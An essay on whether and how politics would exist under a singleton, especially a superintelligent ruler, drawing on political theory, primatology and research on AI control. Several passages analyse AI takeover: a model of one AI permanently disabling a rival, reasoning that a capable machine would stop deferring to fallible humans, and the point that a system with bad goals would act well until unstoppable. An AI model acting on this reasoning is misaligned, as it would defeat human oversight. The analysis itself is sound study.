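# How politics under a singleton might differ from human politics

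## What a singleton is and what counts as politics

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the top and nothing can threaten its position. Writers on the long-term future use the idea to discuss world governments, global dictatorships and, above all, superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person or state. Human politics developed under rulers who were about as clever as the people they ruled and who eventually died. Whether anything recognisable as politics would survive under a ruler without those limits depends partly on what singletons are like and partly on what the word "politics" means. Human politics already differs greatly from the dominance struggles of other social animals, so one might infer that a superintelligence's politics would differ as much from ours.

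### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He says the agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

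What counts as the highest level depends on who else is within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation could reach it.

The definition doesn't specify what form the agency must take. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity was strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds an "upload", a human mind that is copied onto a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, and which then takes over the world.

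He also allows forms that stretch the word "agency" a good deal. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and the agency would then consist of those values and everyone who holds them. Or a moral code that tells its followers to treat one another better than outsiders might spread across the world. Once enough people followed it and could reliably check on one another, the holdouts would do better by joining, and the code would become universal without conquest. If it prescribed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, it too would be a singleton.

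These examples all share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, which independent powers may be unable to end. The concept is therefore much broader than world government, and Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might enforce only certain background conditions, such as security, and rule so lightly that people hardly noticed it in their daily dealings. That possibility is a problem for at least one standard definition of politics.

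### One mind at the top, or many

For a question about politics, the most useful way to divide these forms is by how many minds with their own aims make the decisions at the top. In a composite singleton, many minds make them together. The world republic is the obvious example. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. A unitary singleton has one agent at the top with one set of goals, and the main candidate is a superintelligent machine.

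The composite kind raises few puzzles. A world republic would have parties, lobbies and constitutional quarrels for the same reasons that existing republics have them. It would lack foreign enemies, which is a large change, but political scientists would still recognize its politics. A world dictatorship is closer to the composite kind than its name suggests, because a human dictator relies on other people to carry out orders, and those people want things for themselves. The case of converged values is harder to place, because it has many minds, as a republic does, but they share one set of goals and so act as a single agent.

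The unitary singleton is the hard case because it seems to remove the material that politics works on. Nobody sits at the top table to bargain with or outvote. Yet the world below need not be empty or uniform. It could hold billions of residents, human or artificial minds with interests of their own, who want incompatible things from the ruler and from one another. (Whether a superintelligence would really be one agent all the way down is a further question, and not an easy one.)

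### Whether a singleton will form

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to international bodies. He also pointed to technologies such as surveillance that might help one agency keep control, though he granted that others, such as cryptography, might make control harder. The historical trend is suggestive at best, because political units of every kind so far have had rivals of about their own size, so history contains no example of a singleton forming.

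Later arguments concern artificial intelligence in particular. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between the first power-seeking general AI and the second. Let *A* be the time the first system needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables its rival, *D* the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's lag in starting. The first system ends up alone whenever

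*A* < *L* + *D*.

The time each system takes to grow to the point where it can fight cancels out, because it appears on both sides. In one of their examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a sole winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance of a sole winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the inputs, which nobody has measured. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be quicker than defences, partly because an attacker in a cyber conflict needs only one weakness the defender has missed. They concede that the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

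The main reason to doubt that a singleton will form is that most scenarios for one need very fast self-improvement. A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can improve itself many times before anyone catches up. If each successor takes three to six months to train, the leader gets through one or two rounds, and if each round yields less than the one before, the followers close the gap. The followers can also form an alliance, which may defeat a system that would beat any one of them alone. A model with one attacker and one defender leaves this out. These points are weak evidence against a singleton, and they have little bearing on whether anyone will try to create one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online post with openly rough odds, gives a two-in-three chance that the leading AI project will try to become the only power. No estimate here deserves much confidence.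 In any case, asking what politics would be like under a singleton assumes that one exists.

### Politics as binding allocation

Suppose a superintelligence rules the Earth, and two towns draw water from the same river. In a dry year there is not enough for both, so the superintelligence sets each town's share and the towns comply. Has anything political happened?

By one of the most widely accepted definitions in political science, it has. David Easton defined a political system as the interactions "through which values are authoritatively allocated for a society", a definition that Rasmussen (1970) examines in *Some Comments on the Concept of the Political System*. *General Theory in Political Science* (1972) explains that "values" means valued things, which may be tangible, like wealth, or intangible, like the observance of a religious norm. Allocation includes both sharing out scarce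 goods and choosing between intangible ones that exclude each other. The word "authoritatively" separates politics from voluntary exchange, so if the two towns traded water for grain, that would be economics. An allocation is authoritative when the people it applies to think they must or ought to obey it, whether out of loyalty, fear of the consequences or some other reason.

The river decision easily fits Easton's formula. The second power in Bostrom's definition, which includes taxation and territory, is close to that formula, so a singleton that openly uses this power has politics almost automatically. The formula doesn't require a contest, a vote or a state. In *The Political System Besieged by the State*, Easton (1981) complained that "the state" had 140 or more definitions, and he wanted political scientists to give up the term. Rasmussen also separates politics from the state, using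 the example of the medieval church, whose decisions people took as binding although the church was not the king. A machine that ruled without ministries or a flag would qualify in the same way.

Easton's definition runs into difficulty if hardly anyone notices the singleton. Suppose the superintelligence never announces the shares. It adjusts something upstream, each town finds less water in the river, and the townspeople blame the weather. Each town gets exactly as much water as it would have if the shares had been announced. But nobody thinks they must obey anything, so on Easton's wording no authoritative allocation has taken place. His later work adds to the difficulty. It ties such allocations to people whom most members of the system recognise as responsible for its daily affairs, and a ruler no one has heard of cannot meet that condition. Hidden rule would therefore be government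 without politics. Some will see this as a flaw in the definition, but it does at least mark a real difference, because a ruler that can arrange the world directly has much less need of anyone's obedience.

A singleton might not make all the binding allocations itself. Rasmussen argued that in Western countries trade unions, employers' associations and central banks belong to the political system, because people treat decisions such as wage agreements as binding, whoever makes them. One objection is that such bodies decide only because the state lets them. Rasmussen called this artificial, because it explains what ordinarily happens by the rare case in which the state steps in. The objection is stronger against a singleton, which could override any bargain without effective resistance. But if the singleton left wages to unions and employers for a century, those bodies would still have set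 wages throughout that time. Residents' own institutions could therefore count as part of politics alongside the singleton.

### Politics as deciding together

Another tradition treats disagreement as central to politics. In *Law and Disagreement*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1999) defends lawmaking by large representative assemblies as especially suitable for people who differ on fundamental principles. His defence rests on what he calls the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, identifies two of these. The members of a group feel the need for a common framework, decision or course of action, and they disagree about what it should be. Waldron models these on the older idea of the circumstances of justice, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. If everyone had unlimited resources, a fair distribution would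 mean nothing. Likewise, a group with no disagreement, or with nothing to settle jointly, would have no occasion for politics.

In the river example, the superintelligence has one set of goals, so there is nobody at the top to disagree with. The towns may still argue bitterly over which has the better claim to the water. Whether that argument is political depends on which of the two circumstances matters more. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, gives the guiding idea of Waldron's book as "Politics is about disagreement", and on that reading the towns' argument looks political enough. Latham-Gambi maintains that the need for a common course of action is more fundamental, and on his reading the towns have lost the more important circumstance because they no longer have that need.

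Latham-Gambi's reasons apply well to a singleton. He separates theoretical disagreement, where people can agree to differ, from practical disagreement about what to do, which they have to resolve because something has to happen. Once the superintelligence is going to set the towns' shares of the water whatever anyone thinks, their disagreement becomes less practical and more theoretical. They can still have opinions about the allocation, as spectators do about a referee's decisions. Latham-Gambi also observes that drawing lots may be perfectly fair and still not be a way of acting collectively. The same is true of a wise decree, which might divide the water better than any agreement the towns would have negotiated, without the towns having decided anything.

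Disagreement also differs from a clash of interests. Two people who both mean to take the last biscuit are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it or has a right to it. Under a singleton that settled every dispute, residents might still want incompatible things but slowly lose the habit of making claims on one another in public terms. This is speculation, but it fits Latham-Gambi's view that a shared political sphere is a fragile achievement that needs upkeep.

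The singleton might instead tell the towns to settle the shares themselves and promise to enforce whatever they agree. Both of Waldron's circumstances of politics would then be present, and the towns' meeting would count as politics by his standard or any other. This would last only as long as the singleton chose not to intervene.

### Politics as a struggle over who dominates

In everyday speech, "politics" often has a narrower meaning, the fight over who is in charge. People engage in politics in this sense when they take sides among rival alliances, each of which wants its own leaders and goals to prevail. Managers do this when they split into factions that back different candidates for chief executive. Governance is the separate job of holding those in charge to their tasks and finding better ways to choose, reward and monitor them. A board that dismisses the chief executive for missing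 targets is engaged in governance.

A unitary singleton ends the struggle for the top position, because a singleton by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy. People could still compete for lesser positions. If the superintelligence let one spokesman represent the river towns, or put some residents in charge of the sluices, people could form alliances to win those roles, much as courtiers once competed for a king's favour.

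The need for governance remains, and arguably grows, because the towns have every reason to care whether their ruler is doing what it exists to do. But the usual tools, dismissal and withheld rewards, work only on someone whose position others can threaten. Perhaps the builders of the superintelligence could design it to accept correction, or it could choose to. If some group of residents could remove it against its will, however, that group would be the agency at the highest level by Bostrom's definition, rather than the machine.

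Whether there would be politics under a superintelligent ruler therefore has no single answer. Easton's definition gives a yes, at least where residents know that they are ruled. Waldron's gives a no wherever the ruler leaves them nothing to decide together. The everyday usage gives a no at the top, with accountability left over as a problem that has lost its familiar solutions. It is more informative to take politics apart, because a singleton could keep some of its working parts while it altered or removed others:

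- how rulers come to power, and what restrains them once they have it
- how rules get enforced, including through officials who act on a ruler's behalf
- how people who disagree reach a joint decision
- how an agency with many parts stays united enough to act as one
- how rival groups, states above all, compete with one another
- how rule passes from one holder to the next, and how the rules themselves change

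## How rulers are made and restrained

A ruler whom others can remove has a reason to care what they want. Among chimpanzees and people, this threat comes mostly from alliances of individuals who are each weaker than the ruler. A singleton by definition faces no such threat, so any restraint on it must have another source.

### Coalitions among chimpanzees and bonobos

Many social animals live in a dominance hierarchy, a ranking in which higher animals take food and mates ahead of lower ones because they can win or threaten a fight. Among chimpanzees, strength alone doesn't settle the ranking, because two males can form a coalition against a third. The best-known case comes from Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where the primatologist Frans de Waal observed the same three males for six years. In *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* (1986), he inferred rank from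 the pant-grunt, a sound that subordinates make to superiors and never the reverse.

In 1976 the oldest male, Yeroen, was the top-ranking, or "alpha", male. When Luit, who was stronger, began to challenge him, all the adult females defended Yeroen. A much younger male, Nikkie, helped Luit against the females but never attacked Yeroen himself, and after several months Yeroen submitted. About a year later Yeroen and Nikkie joined forces against Luit and defeated him, even though almost all the females backed Luit by then. Nikkie became alpha but depended completely on Yeroen. For a time, Yeroen got access to fertile females by calling on Nikkie for help against Luit and on Luit for help against Nikkie.

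In July 1980, when Luit approached a fertile female, Yeroen screamed and held out a hand to Nikkie for help. Nikkie walked away, and Yeroen bit him in the back. Two days later Nikkie and Yeroen, who had been allies, injured each other badly in their night cage, and Luit became alpha, apparently without doing much of the fighting. He had been alpha for ten weeks when the other two attacked him one night in September, and he died the next evening. Nobody saw the attack, but de Waal inferred that Nikkie and Yeroen had worked together because Nikkie had no injuries and Yeroen only superficial ones, although Luit was stronger than Yeroen and at least a match for Nikkie.

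Captivity may have made the ending worse, since a beaten male in a cage cannot leave as he could in the wild. *A Rival Yesterday Is a Friend Today* (Hosaka, 1995) follows a male named Ntologi, who became alpha of a group at Mahale, Tanzania, in 1979 and held the position for nearly twelve years. Meat helped him keep it. *What politicians can learn from chimps* (Tilley) quotes de Waal's account of observations by the primatologist Toshisada Nishida, who saw the alpha take meat from other males, share it with his supporters and give none to his rivals.

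In 1991 the second-ranking male, Kalunde, joined with a huge younger male, Nsaba, and drove Ntologi out. Ntologi spent most of a year on the edge of the group. When the two victors fell out, he came back, retook the alpha position and handed out meat, some of it to Kalunde. For the next three years Ntologi and Kalunde together kept Nsaba subordinate. Now and then Kalunde joined Nsaba in attacking Ntologi, then switched back. Hosaka thought Kalunde was showing Ntologi that he could change partners.

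Among bonobos, the chimpanzee's sister species, female coalitions seem to restrain the males, which are bigger and stronger. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that males submitted in 61 per cent of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities. The figure ranged from 18 per cent in one community and year to 100 per cent in another, and this variation allowed them to compare explanations.

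Of three explanations for why females' power varied, the data supported only coalitions. Females directed 85 per cent of their coalitions at males, and they ranked higher where they formed coalitions more often. This link rests on fifteen community-years of data and weakens to a trend under one version of the statistics, so it is decent evidence for the coalition explanation but well short of proof. The data did not support the other two. If males who keep losing to other males become easy for females to beat, females should have more power where males are numerous, but they did not. Leverage, meaning control over something that others want and cannot simply take by force, did not explain the variation either. When several females appear fertile at once, no male can guard them all, so males should gain less by bullying them, but such periods made no measurable difference.

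### Why the strongest can lose

De Waal compared Luit's fall to a paradox known as "strength is weakness". If Luit has a strength of 5, Nikkie 4 and Yeroen 3 (the numbers are invented), and the side with the larger total wins, then any two can beat the third, so Luit cannot win alone even though he is the strongest.

Suppose also that the winners divide the prize in proportion to their strength.

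| Winning pair | Luit (5) | Nikkie (4) | Yeroen (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luit and Nikkie | 56% | 44% | 0 |
| Luit and Yeroen | 62% | 0 | 38% |
| Nikkie and Yeroen | 0 | 57% | 43% |

Nikkie and Yeroen each do best by allying with the other, so Luit gets nothing. They exclude him because he is strong, and he would have been worth more to either of them as a partner if he had been weaker.

Luit could respond by offering Yeroen half. But then Nikkie could offer Yeroen 55 per cent and keep 45 for himself, which is better than nothing, and Luit could raise his offer again. The bidding has no natural end, because whatever the division, at least one male has a share, and the other two could both gain by joining up to take it. In the ten weeks of Luit's last reign, the males seemed to try every alliance except one between Yeroen and Luit.

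An alpha in this position has to keep sharing with those whose support he needs. This restrains him, but it protects others only while he needs their support. Ntologi gave his rivals no meat for as long as he could manage without their support.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

Chimpanzee coalitions usually replace one alpha with another, but small human societies have often stopped anyone from becoming alpha. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which ordinary members jointly hold down anyone who tries to dominate them. In a 1993 article, reproduced in part by P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he argued that followers do this deliberately. Earlier anthropologists had mostly credited circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can accumulate much. Boehm pointed out that political equality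 also occurs among herders and settled gardeners, so no single way of life can explain it.

Boehm's first survey covered 48 societies, from small bands to settled chiefdoms. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) describes a later, larger survey. For it, Boehm located 339 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers, picked out 150 societies that resembled the people of the late Ice Age because they lacked stored wealth, and coded first 50 and then 65 of them. The coded societies shared the same broad pattern even though they lived in very different environments.

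The sanctions Boehm recorded become harsher as milder ones fail. People gossip about a domineering man, then criticise or ridicule him, then ignore his instructions. If he persists, they may expel or kill him. Boehm's cases include !Kung communities in southern Africa that executed "extremely aggressive men", and Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land that killed men who tried to dominate them. A Yaruro "chief" in South America was killed for making his own deals with outsiders. The group often gives the killing to a close relative of the offender, which avoids the cycle of revenge that someone outside the family would start in societies that feud.

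The age of this pattern is uncertain. Modern foragers are an imperfect guide to people who lived 50,000 years ago, and some anthropologists think early societies varied much more and included settled and ranked communities. The equality Boehm described was also mainly among adult men. Good leaders still benefited from leading, and Gintis and colleagues mention better mating opportunities. They think humans evolved a dislike of being dominated, but they don't claim that humans evolved a taste for equal outcomes. Even so, the executions are hard to explain unless groups policed their leaders.

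### Weapons, language and wealth

Gintis and colleagues trace this change to weapons and language. A chimpanzee is hard to kill because it wakes when attacked and fights back. The primatologist Richard Wrangham described three or four males attacking another for twenty minutes without killing him. A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man in his sleep. The anthropologist James Woodburn, whom they quote, saw this as a levelling force in itself, because even the weakest and least popular man had the means to secretly kill anyone he thought a threat.

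Language made it easier to act together. People could use gossip and informal meetings to share what they knew about a bully and agree on what to do before anyone acted. Language also changed the role of leaders. A band has to decide when to move camp and which alliances to keep, and once no one could control those decisions by force, influence went to people who could persuade.

Weapons arguably did more than coalitions to restrain rulers. A coalition that forms inside a hierarchy tends to produce another hierarchy, as it did in the Arnhem chimpanzee colony, whereas any dominant position is dangerous to hold when everyone is armed. The dates of early weapons are compatible with this but do little to confirm it. The oldest well-preserved weapons that are plainly lethal are wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, and we can learn little from them about who feared whom.

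Strong rulers returned when people began to store wealth, because someone who controls grain or land can pay guards to protect them while they sleep. Gintis and colleagues note that farming led to high political inequality in only a few societies, and that states with a monopoly of force took at least another thousand years to appear. They think military technology kept shifting the balance of power afterwards. Horses were expensive, so they favoured aristocrats. Cannon helped kings to consolidate their states, and the rifle made governments depend on masses of foot soldiers, who could then demand the vote. Hitler and Stalin were dictators who also fielded enormous armies of foot soldiers, so relying on such armies can at most tend to spread political power. But if rulers generally have to share power with those who can fight for or against them, a ruler that needs no human soldiers would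 have less reason to share it with humans.

### Why autocrats need supporters

A human dictator rules through other people, so he has to keep some of them content. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) set out selectorate theory, an attempt to work out how many. They distinguish the selectorate (everyone with some say in choosing the ruler) from the winning coalition (the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power).

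Suppose the selectorate has 10,000 members and the ruler needs the support of 100 of them. A supporter who helps a challenger into office cannot count on a permanent place in the new coalition, because the challenger can choose any 100 of the 10,000. If he picks at random, the supporter has a 1 per cent chance of a place. With a coalition of 5,000, the chance would be 50 per cent. Supporters therefore tend to stay loyal to a ruler who needs few people and could easily replace them, even if he gives them less.

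The size of the coalition also affects how a ruler spends. With 100 million to hand out, he can give 100 supporters a million each, but 5,000 supporters only 20,000 each. Roads and honest courts, which benefit everyone, may please the larger group more. This arithmetic would explain part of the difference between dictatorships and democracies even if their rulers were equally kind. The evidence is more contested than the logic, partly because coalitions are hard to count. Clarke and Stone (2008) also argued, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, that many of the statistical results in *The Logic of Political Survival* do not hold up once democracy is properly controlled for.

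In the decades after the Second World War, most authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means were removed by insiders, the people close enough to give or withhold support. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik classified 303 such leaders. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16. The count leaves out rulers who died peacefully in office or left by the regime's own rules, so it doesn't measure how risky the job is.

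Svolik also describes the "established autocrat", a ruler who has gathered so much power that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Stalin in his later years is the standard example. Within his own borders, he came about as close to being a singleton as any human ruler has, but he still needed policemen to make arrests and clerks to pass on his orders.

### A ruler stronger than everyone combined

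Now add a ruler with a strength of 20 to the three players with 5, 4 and 3. The three together have only 12, so they lose even if all of them join. In general, if the ruler's strength is *R* and the others have strengths *s*₁ to *sₙ*, a coalition can beat the ruler only when

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ* > *R*.

If the sum falls short, every smaller coalition falls short too, and no amount of organising will help.

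A ruler's strength affects bargaining as well as the outcome of a revolt. In the three-player case, nobody can win without a partner, so a partner can ask for something in return. A ruler with a strength of 20 can win alone, so the others cannot trade their support for anything. Game theorists call such a ruler a dictator and the others dummies, meaning players whose joining or leaving a coalition never changes the result.

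No human dictator has ruled by his own strength alone. Suppose a ruler has a strength of 1, his army 50 and the population 30. With the army behind him he has 51 against 30, but if the army changes sides he has 1 against 80. A unitary singleton whose police and factories are parts of itself would not depend on anyone else's strength.

Comparing total strength leaves out surprise attacks, such as Woodburn's poisoned arrow. A ruler stronger than everyone else combined can still be killed in his sleep, so a singleton must also be hard to destroy by surprise. A superintelligence with copies in many places might survive such attacks more easily than any king. But it may not need to be that strong, because rebels have to agree on a plan before they can act, and a ruler that reads every message can stop them while they are still talking. Human dictators already survive by keeping their opponents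 from coordinating, since none of them is stronger than all his subjects combined.

The main constraint on rulers among apes and humans therefore disappears. Three things might take its place: the singleton's own goals, limits that its makers build in, or some continuing need for the residents.

### Restraint through goals

A superintelligence that wanted its residents to live well on their own terms would not need restraining. It would also lack some of the motives that make human rulers cruel. Dictators purge capable subordinates who might replace them, and they divert public money to the people who keep them in office, whom selectorate theory calls the winning coalition. A ruler with no possible rival would have no reason to purge anyone, and its winning coalition would be empty, so it would have no one to bribe.

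But a ruler who needs no coalition is also under no pressure to provide roads and courts. The selectorate model can't predict how such a ruler will spend, because that depends entirely on what the ruler wants. Coalitions could restrain good and bad rulers alike, as chimpanzees could limit Luit without knowing what he was really like. Without that restraint, everyone has to rely on the ruler's goals being good.

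Residents could not easily check whether the singleton's goals were good. Good behaviour before it became supreme would be weak evidence, since a system with bad goals would also have had reason to behave well while others could still stop it. Good behaviour afterwards would be stronger evidence, because the singleton would no longer need to pretend, but by then residents could not act on what they learned.

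The philosopher Philip Pettit raises a different objection in *Republicanism* (1997), which applies even if the ruler's goals are excellent. A kind master may never interfere with his slave, but the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this condition domination, and everyone living under a singleton would be in it permanently. Defenders of a benevolent singleton can reply that a ruler which firmly will not harm people is, for practical purposes, unable to harm them. Whether that is enough depends on how firmly the singleton's goals are fixed.

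### Limits built in by the makers

Constitutions limit human rulers because other people enforce them. When a court rules against a president, the decision takes effect if officials and soldiers follow the court. No one can enforce a constitution against an unstoppable ruler, so any limit has to be part of how the ruler makes decisions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple model of how a machine might accept human restraint. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Its goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case it is and blocks the bad one,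 asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore chooses to defer, because the human's veto contains information it lacks.

A machine's reason to ask a human before acting depends on two conditions that may not hold for a superintelligence. The first is that the human is right often enough. If the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, asking first is worth 6 − 10*e* and acting at once is worth 2, so the machine does better by ignoring the human when the error rate exceeds 40 per cent. The second is that the machine is uncertain what the human wants. A superintelligence would presumably learn a great deal about people and find that they are often mistaken, so its reason to defer would weaken as it became more capable.

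Its makers could instead make deference a fixed part of what the system wants, so that it doesn't depend on such calculations. The system would then have a reason to preserve the limit, much as an honest person doesn't look for a pill that would make lying easier. A rule that only obstructs the system's other goals is less promising, because a very capable agent would always have a reason to get around it. No one has shown how to make a superintelligence reliably want to defer, and if the attempt went wrong, nobody could repair it.

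### A continuing need for residents

For most of recorded history, rulers have depended on their subjects for taxes and armies, so a king who wanted money for a war had to bargain with the people who had it. Oil states are a partial test of what happens when rulers depend on their subjects less. Their governments can get their income from wells that a small workforce runs, so they can do without most of their citizens' taxes.

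Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes reduce the demand for representation and that oil money pays for patronage and internal security. Haber and Menaldo (2011) replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. They followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income rose. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, answered that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and started to keep most of the profit.

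On balance, oil probably helps existing autocrats survive, while established democracies such as Norway can absorb it. That would be mildly encouraging if a singleton grew out of democratic institutions, but Norway's institutions survived partly because citizens could still have defended them. Oil states are also far from the extreme case of a state that doesn't need its people for anything, which nobody has observed. They need soldiers and engineers, and many spend heavily on subsidies and public jobs, which makes sense when people could still rebel.

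*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to artificial intelligence. The paper argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. As machines replace people as workers, officials and soldiers, strikes and tax revolts lose their force, and votes may have less influence on institutions that no longer need the voters. This can happen through a long series of replacements that each look sensible at the time, even if no machine seizes power.

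Pensioners do well in most rich democracies, although those societies don't need their labour. But pensioners vote and have children who vote, so their treatment shows what people with political power do for those they care about. It is weaker evidence of how people with no power at all would be treated.

Much of the pressure to replace people that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes comes from competition, because firms and governments that keep people in slow or expensive roles lose ground to those that don't. A singleton has no competitors, so it could keep residents in useful work for as long as it wished. It could also dispense with them without harming itself, so their position would depend on its goals.

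Replacing human staff would remove a restraint on rulers, because staff can refuse orders. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher 2025) counts this among the "implicit guardrails" of present institutions. Employees may turn down an illegal task or tell the public about it, and Fisher thinks most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. A leader with a fully automated army would not face such refusals. Gintis and colleagues likewise call robots that could replace foot soldiers perhaps the most important threat to democracy, although at the time they thought poor energy storage was holding such robots back.

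Fisher may be too confident about soldiers. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the army went in without him. But even rare refusals can matter. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Someone planning a large-scale crime has to worry about hundreds of people who might refuse.

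Automated staff could in principle refuse too, if their makers built them to reject unlawful orders. Fisher also wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI to oversee the executive. These ideas are promising in a world with several centres of power, but less so under a unitary singleton. If the machines are parts of the singleton, their refusal is just the singleton changing its mind. If they are separate agents, the singleton is stronger and can replace them.

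A singleton might also need residents if its goals include something only they can supply, such as their willing consent or friendship. Residents would then have what bonobo researchers call leverage, because force cannot produce willing consent and they could withhold it to bargain. But the leverage would last only while the singleton wanted their consent, and a very persuasive ruler might learn to obtain it while conceding little.

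### What residents would still compete for

If the singleton stayed neutral in its residents' quarrels, they could still form coalitions over anything it left to them, such as the leadership of a town or the best land. It would probably forbid violence, as dominant male chimpanzees break up fights, but people have long competed by other means. If it took sides, the side it backed would win, whoever else joined, so residents would do better to seek its favour than to form alliances with each other.

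Human lobbyists offer money, votes or expertise, and a singleton could do without the first two. It might still listen to information and argument, especially about what residents want. Suppose two river towns would each like an extra allocation of water, worth 100 to whichever gets it. In a standard model of lobbying proposed by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort. Each town then does best to spend 25. Together they use up half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance it would have had if neither had spent anything.

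A singleton that could not be swayed by effort would end the waste of trying to sway it, but it would find it harder to stop residents from changing the facts on which it bases its decisions. If it gives more water to whichever of two towns needs more, both have a reason to plant thirsty orchards. The added need is real, and the singleton's meters will confirm it. The singleton could ignore needs that people had created to win a larger share, but then it would have to judge their motives, and residents would compete to appear sincere.

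People could still compete for rank without the ruler's involvement. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, whom Gintis and colleagues quote, observed that people gain standing by mediating disputes and organising defence, ritual and exchange. A singleton would take over defence and could take over mediation. It would have less reason to run festivals or trade among people, so those who organised these well could still become important to their neighbours.

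## Rules, offices and delegation

Many institutions of human government exist because a human ruler has to act through other people, who may not do what he wants. A singleton that could act through copies of itself would have much less use for these institutions. It might mediate disputes without a court. In some monkey groups, a few powerful males stop other animals' fights without laws, judges or officials.

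### Peacekeeping without rules

In the summer of 1998, Jessica Flack watched 84 pigtailed macaques in an outdoor compound in the US state of Georgia. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) report in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* that the top-ranking female and three of the group's four adult males did most of the effective peacekeeping. These four averaged 34.5 effective interventions each, compared with 5.8 for the other adults and near-adults, although they stepped into fewer than a fifth of the group's aggressive incidents. Peacekeepers in this species often intervene without taking sides, and sometimes end a fight just by approaching.

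To test how the peacekeeping affected the rest of the group, the researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days about two weeks apart, and compared those days with ordinary ones. They left the female in place because removing her might have upset the ranking among the other females. While the males were away, aggression increased, especially from animals joining others' fights, and friendly contact and reconciliation declined.

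Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same experiment to map who groomed, played and sat with whom. Taking three males out of a group also removes their links to the others, so the researchers compared the group without them to records of ordinary days with the males deleted. No other animal took over the policing while the males were gone. The remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners than in the edited records, so they had changed their own behaviour, apparently by keeping to safer partners.

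Low-ranking animals attacked higher-ranking ones less often than usual, which is evidence against the disorder having come from a struggle for the vacant ranks. A bigger worry is that the result comes from one captive group. Flack (2005) notes that policing of this kind is rare in hierarchical groups of macaques and baboons, although chimpanzees do it. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, suggests that policing may stabilize only groups in which power is similarly unequal. Pigtailed macaques silently bare their teeth to acknowledge another animal's power, and in this group the three males received far more of these signals than any other animal.

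Power under a singleton would be more unequal than in any monkey group. If the macaque pattern carries over at all, a singleton might keep the peace with very few interventions, and the main benefit might be that residents felt safe enough to deal with strangers. But a male macaque's approach can end a fight only because the others know what he can do. A singleton that hid its existence would deter nobody, so it would have to physically stop each fight it wanted to prevent.

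### Rules that people can state

A young macaque has to watch fights or get into one to learn which fights the males will stop. People put their rules into words, so they can teach a rule to someone who has never seen anyone break it. They can also argue about whether it covers a new case and quote it against the person who enforces it.

People will often help to enforce a rule even when breaking it doesn't affect them. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher gave one player 100 points to share with a second player who had none. A third player, the observer, could spend points of his own to reduce the first player's total. Almost two-thirds of observers spent points to punish a player who had shared less than half. In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl and colleagues found that dominant chimpanzees retaliated against an animal that stole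 their own food but did nothing when it stole another's, even if the victim was a relative.

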